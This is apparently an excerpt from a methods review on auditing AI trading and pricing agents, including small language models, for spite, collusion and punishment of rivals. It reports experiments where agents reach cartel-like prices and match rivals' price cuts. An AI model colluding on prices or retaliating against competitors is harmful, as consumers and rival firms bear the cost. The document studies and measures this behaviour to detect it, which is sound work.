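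To check the method, Tran and Yu ran copies without any deviation and measured how much the markets drifted apart by chance. Models run on their own computers gave the same answer in both copies in 94–98% of calls, compared with 23–45% for models accessed through OpenAI's servers, which made the latter results noisier. They used agents that could not collude as placebos, such as a trader with no competitor or an agent that considered only the current period, and agents known to punish as positive controls. They also multiplied every price by ten, because an agent that had adapted to its market should scale its prices by the same factor, while one following a fixed rule might not.

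The study used two markets, the first of which was a pricing game between two firms. In the second market, traders who knew an asset's value placed orders with a market maker, who saw only the total order. A trader in this market could punish an overly aggressive competitor by trading more aggressively itself.

The first agents were Q-learners, simple reinforcement learners that keep a table of how good each action has been in each situation. In the pricing game, they answered a price cut with one 1.3 times as large, which made the original cut unprofitable, so they served as a positive control. In the trading market, they traded almost as cautiously as a cartel would but never reacted to a deviation. They had abandoned aggressive orders during training because random noise made those orders look bad.

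### What the language models learned

Tran and Yu also trained small language models, mostly one with 0.6 billion parameters. When two copies of that model played the pricing game, their behaviour depended on the opponent each had trained against. The table shows typical results from the first training run against each opponent.

| Opponent in training | Price against a copy of itself | Cut in response to each dollar of a forced 10% cut | Gain to the firm that cut, as a share of one period's Nash profit |
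|---|---|---|---|
| A copy of itself | Close to the Nash price | 0.00 | −0.08 |
| A rival that copied its last price | Twice the cost | 0.00 | +0.39 |
| A rival that often undercut it | Twice the cost | 1.00 | −0.18 |

The agents in the last two rows charged the same prices and earned almost the same profits, about 1.5 times the Nash profit. Agents trained against the copying rival learned not to undercut, but did not respond when a rival undercut them. Agents trained against the undercutting rival matched its cuts. This made a 10% cut unprofitable in only four of nine training runs, and in the first run cuts of up to 5% were still profitable.

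No language model learned on its own to start a price war, although that would have stopped the rival's undercutting and earned about 5% more than the best alternative. In each of the nine runs, the agent tried it only 5 to 23 times in roughly 40,000 opportunities. When Tran and Yu replaced one in ten of the agent's answers with a price war and let it learn from the result, it adopted the tactic in all four runs. This did not happen when they forced the price wars but left them out of the learning update. A test for spite should therefore account for the possibility that an agent refrains from a costly attack because it has hardly ever tried one.

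Among models that had only a prompt and no market training, no trader punished rivals unless told to. In the pricing game, only GPT-5.2 punished rivals. It matched 10% price cuts almost exactly, but reached cartel-like prices in only two of eight sessions. It mentioned price wars or retaliation in 46% of its responses. Other pricing agents mentioned them in up to 16% of their responses but never retaliated, so an agent's talk of retaliation is weak evidence that it will retaliate.

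### From punishment to spite

The audit tests for punishment, not spite. An agent might match a price cut to deter the next one, to hurt the rival that made it, or simply because it copies prices. Tran and Yu's further tests point to copying. They had one firm raise its price by 10%, and in the two runs they tested, agents trained against the undercutting rival followed the rise as fully as they had followed the cut. Following a rise returns customers to the rival, which a spiteful agent would have little reason to do.

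In one session, a firm suddenly dropped its price to cost in period 99, and the other did the same in period 100, the last. Copying explains the second cut better than revenge does, because the agents also habitually followed price rises. Retaliation in the final period would look vengeful if the agents knew the market was about to end, but they had trained in sessions of only 16 periods and probably didn't know.

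One agent based on another model, Llama-3.2-1B, looked more hostile, but it was probably following a crude habit too. After its rival raised its price by 10%, the agent usually cut its own from about 1.89 to 1.59, which made the rise unprofitable. It had learned to charge 1.59 when a rival undercut it, and it charged that price after any sizeable change, up or down.

To adapt the audit to spite, a tester would leave everyone's actions alone and change what happens to the rival's money. The tester would copy the market just before the agent bids, once for each column of the two-arm table. In each copy, the agent would read a note explaining how the rival's account will work, and all the notes would be the same length.

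Two positive controls would show whether the test works. An agent trained on its own profit minus a quarter of the rival's, one auction at a time, should bid 0.6 in arm one and 0.5 in arm two. An agent trained on its own profit over both days should bid 0.5 in arm one and 0.6 in arm two. If the test can't recover these known motives, its results are weak evidence about an unfamiliar agent. An agent trained only on its own profit from the current auction could serve as a placebo, because none of the notes should change its bid.

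A note saying that the rival will receive 0.045 could change the bid merely because it contains that number. When Tran and Yu added the line "Reference price: 1.34" to the pricing prompt, the untrained 0.6-billion-parameter model opened at exactly that price in 51% of sessions. Of the 19 trained versions they tested, 16 did so in at least 97% of sessions. The tester should therefore describe the rule in words or put the same numbers in every copy.

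Multiplying all values and prices by ten is a useful extra check. An agent that bids 0.6 based on the payoffs should then bid 6. Tran and Yu found that some of their trained pairs charged twice their cost in the original currency but fell to the Nash price or below in the new one, so these pairs had partly learned a rule about particular numbers.

A tester also needs several independently trained agents. Most of the trained agents in this study behaved nearly the same way in every session, so repeating a session added little information. Four enforcing runs out of nine are consistent with a true rate from 14% to 79%. The 16 auctions per arm mentioned above would show how one agent behaves, but not how often such training produces spite.

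### Human bidders who know what a rival stands to gain

Experimenters have varied what human bidders know about each other's payoffs. *Spite and Reciprocity in Auctions* reports an experiment with 84 economics students at Shinshu University in Japan. In one condition, two bidders competed for an item worth 700 yen to one and 800 yen to the other, and both knew these values. In the other condition, each bidder's value was drawn at random between 500 and 800 yen, and bidders knew only their own value.

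When the students knew both values, those with the lower value overbid in 47% of second-price auctions, compared with 20% for those with the higher value. Of the 84 students, 39 overbid at least half the time when they had the lower value. When the students knew only their own value, they bid within 1% of it on average. The researchers had also predicted that higher-value bidders would bid less when they knew both values, in retaliation for the overbidding, but this comparison did not support that prediction.

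Bidders overbid more when they could see that a rival stood to gain, which fits spite, but the same information also let them harm the rival at less cost to themselves. A student with a value of 700 who expects a bid of 800 can bid 750 and take 50 yen from the rival at no cost. A student with a value of 650 who knows only that the rival's value lies between 500 and 800 loses about 4 yen on average by bidding 700, and takes about 21 yen from a truthful rival. Someone who harms others only when it costs nothing would overbid in the first case but not in the second.

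The article also describes an experiment in which Cooper and Fang gave bidders imprecise information about a rival's value. The overbidding was consistent with both spite and "joy of winning", the pleasure of getting the item regardless of what happens to the rival.

An experimenter could separate these explanations by telling bidders both values and changing how much of its profit the rival keeps. In a second-price auction, a rival that cares only about its own money should still bid truthfully if it keeps half of its profit, because the same bid is best for it either way. Each yen added to the price then costs the rival only half a yen, so a spiteful bidder does less harm by raising the price and should overbid less. A bidder that overbids because it enjoys winning should bid the same as before.

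A rival who keeps nothing has no reason to bid sensibly, so the experimenter can replace the rival with a computer program that bids as a person would and earns money for nobody. If overbidding continues against the program, it can't come from a wish to make someone poorer, and confusion about the rules becomes a more likely cause. If it stops, spite is one explanation, but bidders may also enjoy beating a person more than beating a machine. To rule that out, the experimenter could keep the human rival, let the program choose the rival's bids, and pay the rival a fixed sum whatever the outcome.

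## Estimating the weight on rivals' payoffs from observed bids

Repaying a rival, or replacing it with a program, requires control over the market. A regulator investigating past auctions usually has only the records. The regulator can still estimate the spite weight λ from them, but must make assumptions about how the agent and its rivals chose their bids.

### From a log of bids to a number

For a second-price auction with one rival, the estimate takes five steps:

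1. Record the agent's value, both bids, the winner and the price in every auction.
2. Estimate how the rival bids. Let $G(b)$ be the share of its bids below $b$, and $g(b)$ the density of its bids at $b$.
3. Write down the condition under which the agent's bid is the best one for a given λ.
4. Solve that condition for λ.
5. Draw a new sample from the recorded auctions at random, allowing repeats, and redo steps 2 to 4. After many such draws, the range that holds the middle 95% of the results is an approximate 95% interval.

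The agent's value is the information most likely to be missing from the log. Without it, a bid of 0.6 could be the truthful bid of an agent that values the item at 0.6. Many trading programs receive their value as an input, such as a customer's price limit, so a developer can log it.

The condition in step 3 compares what a slightly higher bid costs the agent with what it costs the rival:

$$(b-v)\,g(b)=\lambda\,\bigl[\,1-G(b)+(w-b)\,g(b)\,\bigr].$$

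The left side is the agent's cost from sometimes winning at a price above its value. The bracket on the right is the rival's loss. The rival still wins with probability $1-G(b)$ and pays more. Occasionally the agent outbids the rival instead, and the rival loses $w-b$, where $w$ is the value of a rival that bids $b$.

Consider again a bid of 0.6 at a value of 0.5. If the rival is truthful and its values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, then $g=1$, $1-G=0.4$ and $w=b$. The condition becomes 0.1 = 0.4λ, so λ = 0.25. If both bidders are instead in symmetric equilibrium, the formula given earlier puts the rival's bids between 0.2 and 1, so $g=1.25$ and $1-G=0.5$, and a rival that bids 0.6 has a value of 0.5. The condition becomes 0.125 = 0.375λ, so λ = 1/3, or α = 0.25 in Brandt and colleagues' notation.

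The difference comes from the rival's value, not from its bids near 0.6, since $(1-G)/g$ is 0.4 in both cases. Beating a truthful rival at 0.6 costs that rival nothing, while beating the equilibrium rival there spares it a loss of 0.1. The tester can't tell from the rival's bids alone which rival the agent faced, because a truthful rival with values between 0.2 and 1 would bid exactly like the equilibrium rival. The tester also needs the rival's values, or a good reason to think that the rival bids truthfully.

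The interval for λ depends on how noisy the bids are. Suppose the agent's bids at a value of 0.5 average 0.6 with a standard deviation of 0.1, and the tester already knows how the rival bids. With 100 auctions, the 95% interval runs from about 0.19 to 0.31 against a truthful rival, and from 0.24 to 0.46 under the equilibrium assumption. With 16 auctions against a truthful rival, it runs from 0.11 to 0.42. None of these intervals allows for the chance that the assumption about the rival is wrong.

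The tester averages the bids before solving for λ, and this order affects the estimate. If half of the bids are 0.5 and half are 0.7, solving from the average bid of 0.6 gives 0.25, while solving for each bid separately gives 0 and 0.67, which average 0.33.

We can check this approach with auctions at other values. Against the truthful rival, a spiteful agent bids $(v+\lambda)/(1+\lambda)$, so if λ = 0.25, a line fitted through its bids should have a slope of 0.8 and an intercept of 0.2. An agent that adds 0.1 to its value also bids 0.6 at a value of 0.5. But its implied λ rises from 0.125 at a value of 0.1 to 1 at a value of 0.8, which is inconsistent with a constant spite weight.

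Bids in first-price auctions give much less precise estimates of λ. If λ is near 0.25 and the average bid at a value of 0.5 has a standard error of 0.01, the standard error of the estimated λ is about 0.03 in the second-price auction with a truthful rival. In the equilibrium of a first-price auction, it is about 0.10 with two bidders and 0.33 with ten.

With several rivals, the estimate may also mix up how strongly an agent dislikes them with how many of them it dislikes. Chen and Kempe (2012), in *Bayesian Auctions with Friends and Foes*, let every bidder have a separate weight for each rival. They find the resulting equations too complicated to solve in general, but they solve the case in which each of $n$ bidders has the same spite weight λ towards $d$ rivals and is neutral towards the rest. For evenly spread values, their first-price equilibrium is

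$$b(v)=\left(1-\frac{1}{n+\lambda d}\right)v.$$

Bids depend on the weight λ and the number of rivals d it applies to only through the product λd. Among seven bidders, a weight of 0.6 on two rivals' payoffs and a weight of 0.2 on all six rivals' payoffs both lead to bids of about 88% of value. Data from auctions in which some of the rivals did not bid would help to distinguish the two cases. A tester can use such data without solving for an equilibrium by evaluating the agent's own optimality condition at the bids that rivals actually made.

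### Spite and risk aversion in first-price auctions

A risk-averse bidder prefers a safer profit to a riskier one with the same average. In a first-price auction, it bids higher than a risk-neutral bidder would, accepting a smaller profit for a better chance of winning. When values are uniformly distributed, its bids can exactly match a spiteful bidder's.

To prove this, let $n$ bidders have values spread evenly between 0 and 1, and let each of the agent's rivals bid a fixed fraction $s$ of its value. If the agent bids $b$, it wins with probability $P=(b/s)^{n-1}$. A bidder with relative risk aversion ρ gets utility $x^{1-\rho}$ from a profit of $x$, so it maximises $P\,(v-b)^{1-\rho}$. Setting the derivative of the logarithm to zero gives

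$$\frac{n-1}{b}=\frac{1-\rho}{v-b}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad b=\frac{(n-1)v}{n-\rho}.$$

A risk-neutral but spiteful agent gains twice when it overtakes a rival. It earns $v-b$, and it stops a rival with a value of $b/s$ from earning $b/s-b$. In return, it pays more whenever it would have won anyway. Its best bid therefore satisfies

$$\frac{n-1}{b}\left[(v-b)+\lambda\left(\frac{b}{s}-b\right)\right]=1.$$

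In symmetric equilibrium, a rival that bids the same as the agent has the same value, so $b/s=v$. The bracket shrinks to $(1+\lambda)(v-b)$. Since $1/(1+\lambda)=1-\alpha$, the condition is

$$\frac{n-1}{b}=\frac{1-\alpha}{v-b}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad b=\frac{(n-1)v}{n-\alpha}.$$

This is the risk-averse bidder's equation with α in place of ρ. When α = ρ, the bids are the same at every value and for any number of bidders, so neither more auctions nor auctions with more bidders will distinguish the two models.

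Rivals that depart from equilibrium will. Consider two bidders, with ρ = 0.5 for a risk-averse agent and α = 0.5, or λ = 1, for a spiteful one. At a value of 0.3, their best bids are:

| Rival's bid as a share of its value | Risk-averse agent | Spiteful agent |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| 67% (equilibrium) | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 80% | 0.20 | 0.17 |

A rival that bids half its value keeps a large profit when it wins, so the spiteful agent bids higher to stop it. The risk-averse agent cares only about its own chance of winning, and a change in how much the rival shades its bids changes that chance by the same proportion at every bid. The two agents are easier to tell apart in second-price auctions, because truthful bidding is a best response there whatever the bidder's attitude to risk.

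### An auction where the two predictions diverge

Kirchkamp and Mill (2019), in *Spite vs. risk*, compared spite and risk aversion as explanations in a second-price all-pay auction, where the higher of two bidders wins and both pay the lower bid. A loser pays its own bid and gets nothing, so raising a bid is a gamble, and risk aversion lowers bids. Spite makes losing more painful, and it also makes raising a losing bid less painful, because each extra dollar the loser pays costs the winner a dollar too. Spite therefore raises bids, except when a bidder's value for the prize is very high.

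They ran the all-pay auction with 138 people at the University of Jena in 2015 and a first-price auction with another 106 in 2017. Values ranged from 0 to 100. In each of 15 rounds, participants stated what they would bid at eleven values, and the computer then used those bids to play ten auctions. Beforehand, a series of lottery choices measured their risk aversion. A questionnaire, an auction task and a set of choices between ways of dividing money measured their spitefulness.

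In the all-pay auction, most people bid more than a selfish, risk-neutral bidder would, up to quite high values. The equilibrium formula with spite fit the bids significantly better than the selfish formula, with an estimated spite weight of 0.664. The best-fitting risk-averse bidder was practically risk-neutral, so risk aversion explained none of the overbidding. Consistent with these fits, participants overbid on average by 3.70 points more for each extra unit of the combined spite score (standard error 1.67) and by 7.39 points less for each extra unit of measured risk aversion (standard error 3.05).

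The first-price auction gave less support. Neither measure predicted how much people overbid on average. When Kirchkamp and Mill looked at individual bids, the more spiteful participants raised their bids less steeply as their values rose, which is the opposite of what the theory predicts.

The estimate of 0.664 is also hard to reconcile with the study's other data. At a value of 50, a selfish bidder in equilibrium bids 19 in the all-pay auction, and one with that spite weight bids 62. Someone with that weight should also have given up points to harm others in the money-dividing task. One choice there ranged from keeping 100 points and leaving the other person 100 to keeping 85 and leaving 70. Choosing the latter means giving up 15 points to inflict 30 points of harm, or 0.5 per point, and someone with a weight of 0.664 would give up as much as 0.664 per point. Yet only 12% of participants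 gave up anything to harm the other person. The auction estimate probably also reflects something besides spite, perhaps a desire to win or a misjudgement of the odds.

Part of the gap comes from how spite is defined. Kirchkamp and Mill follow earlier auction models and let only the loser feel spite. Under the utility function used for λ here, a spiteful winner would also enjoy seeing the loser pay, and a bid of 62 at a value of 50 would imply λ = 0.53, which is still enough to make the 15-point sacrifice worthwhile. The low bids at the top of the range are not much evidence for spite either, because the selfish equilibrium bid grows without limit as the value approaches 100, so anyone's bid must eventually fall below it.

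### One weight for many bidders

A single fitted λ also assumes all bidders are alike, but in Kimbrough and Reiss's auctions, some losers always raised the winner's price as far as they could and others never did.

Raising the price cost the losers nothing, so their choices show the sign of λ but not its size. Measuring the size requires charging for the harm, so Kirchkamp and Mill added a question about willingness to pay when they adapted the task.

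Of their three measures of spitefulness, the two that involved real choices had a correlation of only 0.14, and the third, a questionnaire, was not significantly correlated with either. A spite weight estimated for one person in one kind of task may therefore be a poor predictor of the same person's spite in other tasks. For trading agents, it is safer to estimate λ separately for each agent, in the market where it operates.

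### Later profit enters the estimate as spite

Bids in a single auction cannot separate spite from an expectation of later profit. Let each dollar that a rival loses today bring the agent κ dollars later, and let δ be the weight that the agent gives to a later dollar. Apart from a constant, the agent then maximises

$$\text{own payoff} - \lambda \times \text{rival's payoff} - \delta\kappa \times \text{rival's payoff}
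= \text{own payoff} - (\lambda+\delta\kappa)\times\text{rival's payoff}.$$

Its bids are exactly those of an agent with a spite weight of λ + δκ and no interest in the future. This is true in every auction format, so switching from first-price to second-price auctions doesn't help distinguish instrumental harm from spite, though it did help with risk aversion.

A spite-free agent with κ = 0.5 and δ = 0.5 bids 0.6 at a value of 0.5 against the truthful rival. The one-auction estimate of its spite weight is 0.25. With 100 auctions, the 95% interval runs from 0.19 to 0.31, and a careless tester would report statistically significant spite. More data would narrow the interval around 0.25, even though the true weight is zero.

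What helps is variation in κ. It should be close to zero in the last auction the two will share, or against a rival with plenty of cash. Suppose the agent meets three rivals and the tester can work out κ for each from their budgets:

| κ for this rival | One-auction estimate |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 |
| 0.2 | 0.26 |
| 0.4 | 0.42 |

A line through these points has an intercept of 0.10, which is λ, and a slope of 0.8, which is δ. The calculation assumes that the agent is equally spiteful towards all three rivals. If it is more spiteful towards those short of cash, the slope will include some spite. An experiment that removes the later profit avoids this problem, because the rival stays the same.

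### Estimation without equilibrium

Learned agents often haven't settled into an equilibrium, especially when their rivals are still learning. Nekipelov, Syrgkanis and Tardos developed a method for estimating what bidders think an item is worth in such markets. It assumes that bidders have little regret, rather than that they are in equilibrium. An agent's regret is how much more it would have earned, on average, if it had used the best single bid throughout the period and everyone else had bid as they did. Many learning rules drive regret towards zero over time, whatever the rivals do.

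The method finds values that would make the agent's regret small. Usually several do, so it outputs a set of possible values, each paired with the regret it implies.

To estimate λ the same way, a tester can record the agent's values and measure regret in terms of own payoff minus λ times the rivals' payoffs. For every alternative bid $b'$, let $\Delta U(b')$ be the extra profit the agent would have earned on average with that bid, and $\Delta R(b')$ the extra profit its rivals would have earned. If the agent's regret is at most ε, then

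$$\Delta U(b') - \lambda\,\Delta R(b') \le \varepsilon \quad\text{for every alternative } b'.$$

An alternative that would have helped the rivals puts a lower limit on λ, and one that would have hurt them puts an upper limit.

Suppose an agent can bid only in tenths, values every item at 0.5 and always bids 0.6 against the truthful rival. Bidding 0.5 would have earned it 0.005 more per auction and the rival 0.045 more, so λ must be at least $(0.005-\varepsilon)/0.045$. Bidding 0.7 would have lowered its payoff by 0.015 and the rival's by 0.035, so λ is at most $(0.015+\varepsilon)/0.035$. The other bids give weaker limits.

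| Regret allowed per auction (ε) | Possible values of λ |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.11 to 0.43 |
| 0.002 | 0.07 to 0.49 |
| 0.005 | 0 to 0.57 |

The agent earns 0.12 per auction on average, so a regret of 0.005 is about 4% of its profit. If a trained agent can earn that much less than its best bid would have earned, this one may not be spiteful. A point estimate of 0.25 would not show this possibility, because it is calculated as if the agent made no error.

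The set is only as accurate as the estimates of the rivals' extra profit, which depend on how much the rivals valued the items. If the tester knows only a range for those values, the set should include every λ that fits some value in the range. It is also better to leave out the early part of a log, when the agent was still learning and its regret was high.

The regret calculation holds the rivals' recorded bids fixed, so it ignores anything they would have done differently after losing less money. It therefore also counts profit from draining a rival's budget as spite, and the method returns a set of values for λ + δκ.

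### Modelling the mistakes

A tester can instead describe how the agent makes mistakes and estimate that along with λ. The usual model gives each possible action a probability proportional to

$$\exp\bigl(\beta\,[\text{own payoff} - \lambda\times\text{rivals' payoffs}]\bigr).$$

The number β is the agent's precision. At β = 0 the agent chooses at random, and when β is large it almost always picks the action it ranks highest.

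Suppose an agent can pay 1 dollar to make its rival lose 4, and does so half the time. It may have λ = 0.25, which would make it indifferent, or it may be choosing at random. If the harm rises to 8 dollars at the same cost, a random agent still chooses it half the time, while an agent with λ = 0.25 and β = 1 chooses it 73% of the time. We can therefore estimate both λ and β by varying the cost and the harm separately.

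Ignoring the noise can make an unspiteful agent appear spiteful. An unspiteful agent with a value of 0.2 might scatter its bids around 0.2 in a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.2. If it can't bid below 0, the curve is cut off there and the average bid rises to about 0.26. Against the truthful rival, the simple formula then gives λ = 0.08. At a value of 0.8, the upper limit of 1 lowers the average bid instead, and the formula gives λ = −0.22, which would mean the agent prefers its rival to do well.

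Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026), in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, extend this approach to games of up to five rounds. They jointly estimate a language model's preferences, its precision, how much it discounts later rounds, how often it looks only one round ahead, how strongly it tends to repeat its last action, and how often it picks an action at random. In principle, this addresses the problem of later profit, because the model of the agent includes what its action will bring in later rounds.

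Abels and colleagues tested Gemma 4 31B, Muse Glimmer 30B and Qwen 3.8 27B in three games about contributing to or using up a shared resource. Each language model played 500 scenarios per game against a scripted partner and was given the partner's rule in the prompt. In most conditions, the prompt also specified what the language model should care about, so the researchers could compare their estimates with the instructions. The joint model predicted choices in new scenarios better than a model that assumed nearly perfect planning.

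Their utility function would need a change before anyone used it to look for spite. If $X$ is the agent's money, $Y$ the partner's and $E$ an environmental outcome, it is

$$U = m\,[(1-a)X + aY] - q\,|X-Y| + hE,$$

up to a scale factor. The weight $a$ on the partner's money lies between 0 and 1, so it can't be negative. Hostility can enter only through a negative $q$, which means that the agent likes inequality. With $m=0.8$, $q=-0.2$ and the other weights at zero, this comes to $X-0.2Y$ when the agent is ahead, as for a spiteful agent with λ = 0.2. When the agent is behind, it comes to $0.6X+0.2Y$, and the agent now wants its rival to have more. A bidder that overbids in order to make the winner pay more is usually behind, so the model would misread it in just the situation that matters.

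Without instructions about what to value, all three language models had estimates of $a$ close to zero in every game. Zero is the lowest value the estimation model allows, so a mildly negative weight could produce the same estimates. Allowing $a$ to go below zero would distinguish a mildly negative weight from a weight near zero.

Abels and colleagues came closest to a test with known hostility when they instructed language models to like inequality. Their average estimate from the games was −0.99 when they asked for $q=-1$ and −0.27 when they asked for −0.5. The models may have only partly followed the moderate instruction, or the method may have underestimated how well they followed it.

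Abels and colleagues acknowledge that joint estimation does not uniquely separate preferences from decision-making. Their starting assumptions also favour nearly optimal behaviour, so when the data are ambiguous, the method tends to attribute an odd choice to preferences rather than error. With a trading agent, it would therefore tend to infer spite, and a tester should check whether the result holds under different starting assumptions. Real rivals also don't announce their rules, so an agent may be wrong about what a rival will do, and that error may distort the estimate of the agent's preferences.

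### Spite or dislike of being behind

An agent may also harm a rival only because the rival has more. In *Inferring Hidden Motives*, Stanley, Zhang and Lewis (2025) explain why common experiments can't separate a preference about someone's payoff from a preference about the gap. In a standard dictator game, one person divides a fixed sum with another. While the divider keeps more than half, each extra dollar given away adds 1 to the other person's payoff and takes 2 off the gap. Someone who puts a weight of 0.4 on the other person's payoff therefore behaves exactly like someone who puts a weight of −0.2 on the gap.

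Stanley and colleagues broke this link by drawing all the payoffs at random, so the total and the gap could change independently. In each game, a student chose between two options, each of which gave the student and another player a whole number of points from 1 to 5. They fitted 526 utility functions, with the kind of random errors described above, to the choices and predictions of 73 students. Functions generally fitted much better if they had a separate weight on the other player's payoff and separate weights for being ahead and being behind.

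In the best-fitting function, the students' average weight on their own payoff was 0.68 and their average weight on the other player's was 0.05. A third of them had a negative estimated weight on the other player's payoff. A negative weight is spite in the sense used here, but the share of spiteful students is uncertain because someone whose true weight is zero will get a negative estimate about half the time. In simulations with known preferences, the estimated weights correlated at 0.86 with the true ones, which is good but leaves doubt about anyone near zero. The students also met the same partners repeatedly, so some of the hostile choices could have been retaliation meant to change a partner's behaviour.

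Stanley and colleagues report that the 30 students whose weights were both positive weighted their own payoff about nine times as much as the other player's. That figure is an average of individual ratios, and a few students with a near-zero weight on the other player's payoff can make it very large. On average, the same students gave their own payoff 75.5% of the combined weight, or about three times the other player's share. Since λ is also a ratio of two weights, a median is usually safer to report than an average.

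The same confusion arises in second-price auctions. Let an envious agent lose $e$ units of utility for every unit by which its rival is ahead, and otherwise care only about its own profit. When it loses the auction, it earns nothing and the rival is ahead. When it wins at a price above its value, it makes a loss and the rival is ahead again. In both cases its utility is

$$\text{own payoff} - e\,(\text{rival's payoff} - \text{own payoff}) = (1+e)\,\text{own payoff} - e \times \text{rival's payoff}.$$

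Dividing the agent's objective by $1+e$ shows that it overbids exactly like a spiteful agent with $\lambda = e/(1+e)$. For example, an agent with $e=1/3$ and a value of 0.5 bids 0.6 against the truthful rival, so the usual estimate of $\lambda$ is 0.25.

To separate envy from spite, the tester needs auctions in which the agent is ahead whatever happens. The tester can, for example, credit the agent with an extra dollar before the bidding starts, in an account it can see. If the envious agent compares total balances, it then has nothing to envy and bids 0.5, while the spiteful agent still bids 0.6.

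## Training effects that can be mistaken for spite, or can produce it

An estimate of λ assumes that an agent's bids reflect something it wants, but some bids reflect only where its training stopped.

### Bids that training leaves arbitrary

Reinforcement learning improves a policy only where some actions earn more than others. Suppose an agent with a value of 0.3 faces the same rival in every second-price auction, and the rival always bids its value of 0.8. The agent can bid any multiple of 0.01 from 0 to 1. It soon abandons bids of 0.8 or more, because they can win at a loss. The 80 bids from 0 to 0.79 all lose and earn zero, so nothing in its training favours one over another.

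If the agent picks among these bids at random, it bids 0.395 on average, and the rival pays 0.095 more than it would against a truthful agent. If the agent's value were 0.5, the same random bids would save the rival 0.105. The agent can therefore look hostile or generous depending on its value, although random bidding reflects neither motive.

Kolumbus and Nisan (2021), in *Auctions between Regret-Minimizing Agents*, simulated learning agents and found that the losing agent's bids were arbitrary. Each agent kept a weight for every possible bid and raised the weights of bids that would have earned more. The item was worth 1 to the stronger agent and 0.5 to the weaker one. The stronger agent quickly learned to bid above 0.5 every time. After that, the weaker agent earned zero whatever it bid, so its weights stopped changing and its bids stayed spread between 0 and 0.5. The stronger agent paid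 about 0.27 on average, but would have paid 0.5 if the weaker agent had bid its true value.

The arbitrary bids helped the rival in that case only because Kolumbus and Nisan did not let agents bid above their values. Learning alone does not guarantee that agents avoid such bids. *Selling to Multiple No-Regret Buyers* (2023) treats avoiding them as an extra restriction and calls learners that satisfy it "clever". Kolumbus and Nisan's simulations show that losing bids can stay arbitrary, but not how often an unrestricted agent would hurt its rival. d'Eon, Newman and Leyton-Brown (2024), in *Understanding Iterative Combinatorial Auction Designs via Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, list arbitrary behaviour among actions with the same outcome as a pitfall of training bidders.

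More training may not lead a losing bidder to bid its true value. *Randomized Truthful Auctions with Learning Agents* (Aggarwal, Perlroth and colleagues, 2024) proves, in a model that bars overbidding, that the loser's bids never converge to its true value if the winner learns at least as fast. A change in who wins helps. *Convergence Analysis of No-Regret Bidding Algorithms in Repeated Auctions* (2020) proves that similar learners do become truthful in its setting, where, as Aggarwal and colleagues explain, bidders draw new values every round. The Q-learning bidders in *Artificial Intelligence and Auction Design* (2022) also settled on the standard prediction for second-price auctions. Failure to converge is therefore mainly a concern for agents that keep losing to the same rival.

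As a remedy, Aggarwal and colleagues propose adding enough randomness to the auction that every bid matters, and a tester can use the same idea to make harm costly. Suppose that in one auction in ten, the seller ignores the rival and offers the agent the item at a random price between 0 and 1, which the agent accepts if its bid is at least that high. The agent with a value of 0.3 now loses an average of about 0.012 per auction by bidding 0.79. An agent that cares only about profit should learn to bid 0.3, while one with spite weight λ should bid 0.3 + 9λ, up to 0.79. Even a λ of 0.02 would raise its bid to 0.48.

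The tester should keep the agent's original reward during this extra training. If that reward was profit, a fall to 0.3 shows that nothing in the reward supported the overbid. Like any retraining result, it doesn't show what the old policy was aiming at.

Training many copies with different random seeds also helps, since arbitrary bids should differ from copy to copy. But some programs break ties by taking the last option on a list. If the list runs from low bids to high, every copy of this agent will bid 0.79. Reversing the list would expose this, because the copies would then all bid 0.

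### Unfinished training, exploration and rules from another market

Some harmful bids do cost the agent money, but it hasn't lost often enough to learn to avoid them. In the earlier auction against a truthful rival, an agent that values the item at 0.5 and bids 0.6 wins at a loss in one auction in ten. After 20 auctions, 12% of such agents will not have had a loss, and after 50, only 0.5%. Further training on profit should correct this kind of overbid, so a tester can save copies of the agent during training and check whether the overbid is shrinking.

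Exploration can cause harm even after the agent has learned the right bid. Many learners occasionally act at random to discover better actions, and a developer may forget to turn this off. Suppose an agent bids truthfully except in one auction in ten, when it picks a random bid between 0 and 1. When its value is 0.2, the agent loses an average of 0.0087 per auction and a truthful rival loses 0.0153, so the agent loses 57 cents for each dollar the rival loses. When its value is 0.8, the agent loses the same amount, but the rival gains 0.0147. Switching off exploration should end both effects immediately.

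A rule that made sense in one market can do damage in another. The agent that overbids to drain its rival's budget may keep bidding 0.6 after it moves to a market where rivals can borrow freely, and it then looks spiteful. As with failed predation, retesting the agent in its old market would show where the habit came from.

The best published example of a learned response that looks hostile but probably isn't comes from pricing agents. In *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026) trained 1,024 pairs of Q-learners to set prices and then froze their policies. When the researchers forced one agent to undercut the other for a single period, the other cut its price in 1,013 pairs, and prices then usually recovered. Earlier researchers had interpreted this pattern as punishment.

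But when an agent was forced to raise its price to the monopoly level, its partner still cut its own price in 960 pairs, from about 1.78 to 1.51. Neither deterrence nor revenge explains cutting a price in response to a rival's increase. In 914 pairs, the two policies led back to the same prices from every possible starting point, so prices would have returned after any disturbance. The agents' tables could hold a proper punishment rule, since the researchers could write one in by hand, but training had not produced one.

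Lopes de Moraes and De Losso also matched frozen agents with partners from other training runs. Average prices fell from about 1.78 to about 1.53, close to the competitive level of 1.47. A firm that met one of these agents for the first time might think the agent had started a price war, when it was only applying habits that had worked with its old partner. Tran and Yu's language models also had fixed habits of this kind.

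Rawat (2023) points out in *Designing Auctions when Algorithms Learn to Bid* that poor exploration, sensible budgeting and learned punishment can all reduce a seller's revenue by the same amount. The lost revenue alone would therefore not reveal which of them caused it. Each needs a different remedy, and Rawat finds that advice based on one class of algorithm can backfire with another.

### When the errors lean towards harm

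If twenty independently trained agents each make errors that are equally likely to help or hurt a rival overall, the chance that fifteen or more of the agents hurt it is about 2%. A tester who sees fifteen can reasonably look for a cause, but spite is only one possible cause.

If the agent with a value of 0.3 bids at random among the bids that lose, 61% of its bids will be above its value, because more of the losing bids lie above 0.3 than below it. The tester should therefore also include agents with high values, whose errors will generally be bids below their value.

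A stronger check is a placebo market, in which the tester replaces the rival with a secret minimum price set by the seller and drawn from the same distribution as the rival's bids. Every bid then earns the agent exactly what it earned before, but an overbid no longer takes money from another bidder. If the agent observes only its own value, bids and profits, training in the placebo market is indistinguishable from training in the real one, so the agent will develop the same lean in both, and the lean can't be a response to the rival's loss. If the agent observes its rivals and leans towards harm only when they are present, the case for spite is stronger, though the agent might still have learned a mistaken rule about how to make money from rivals.

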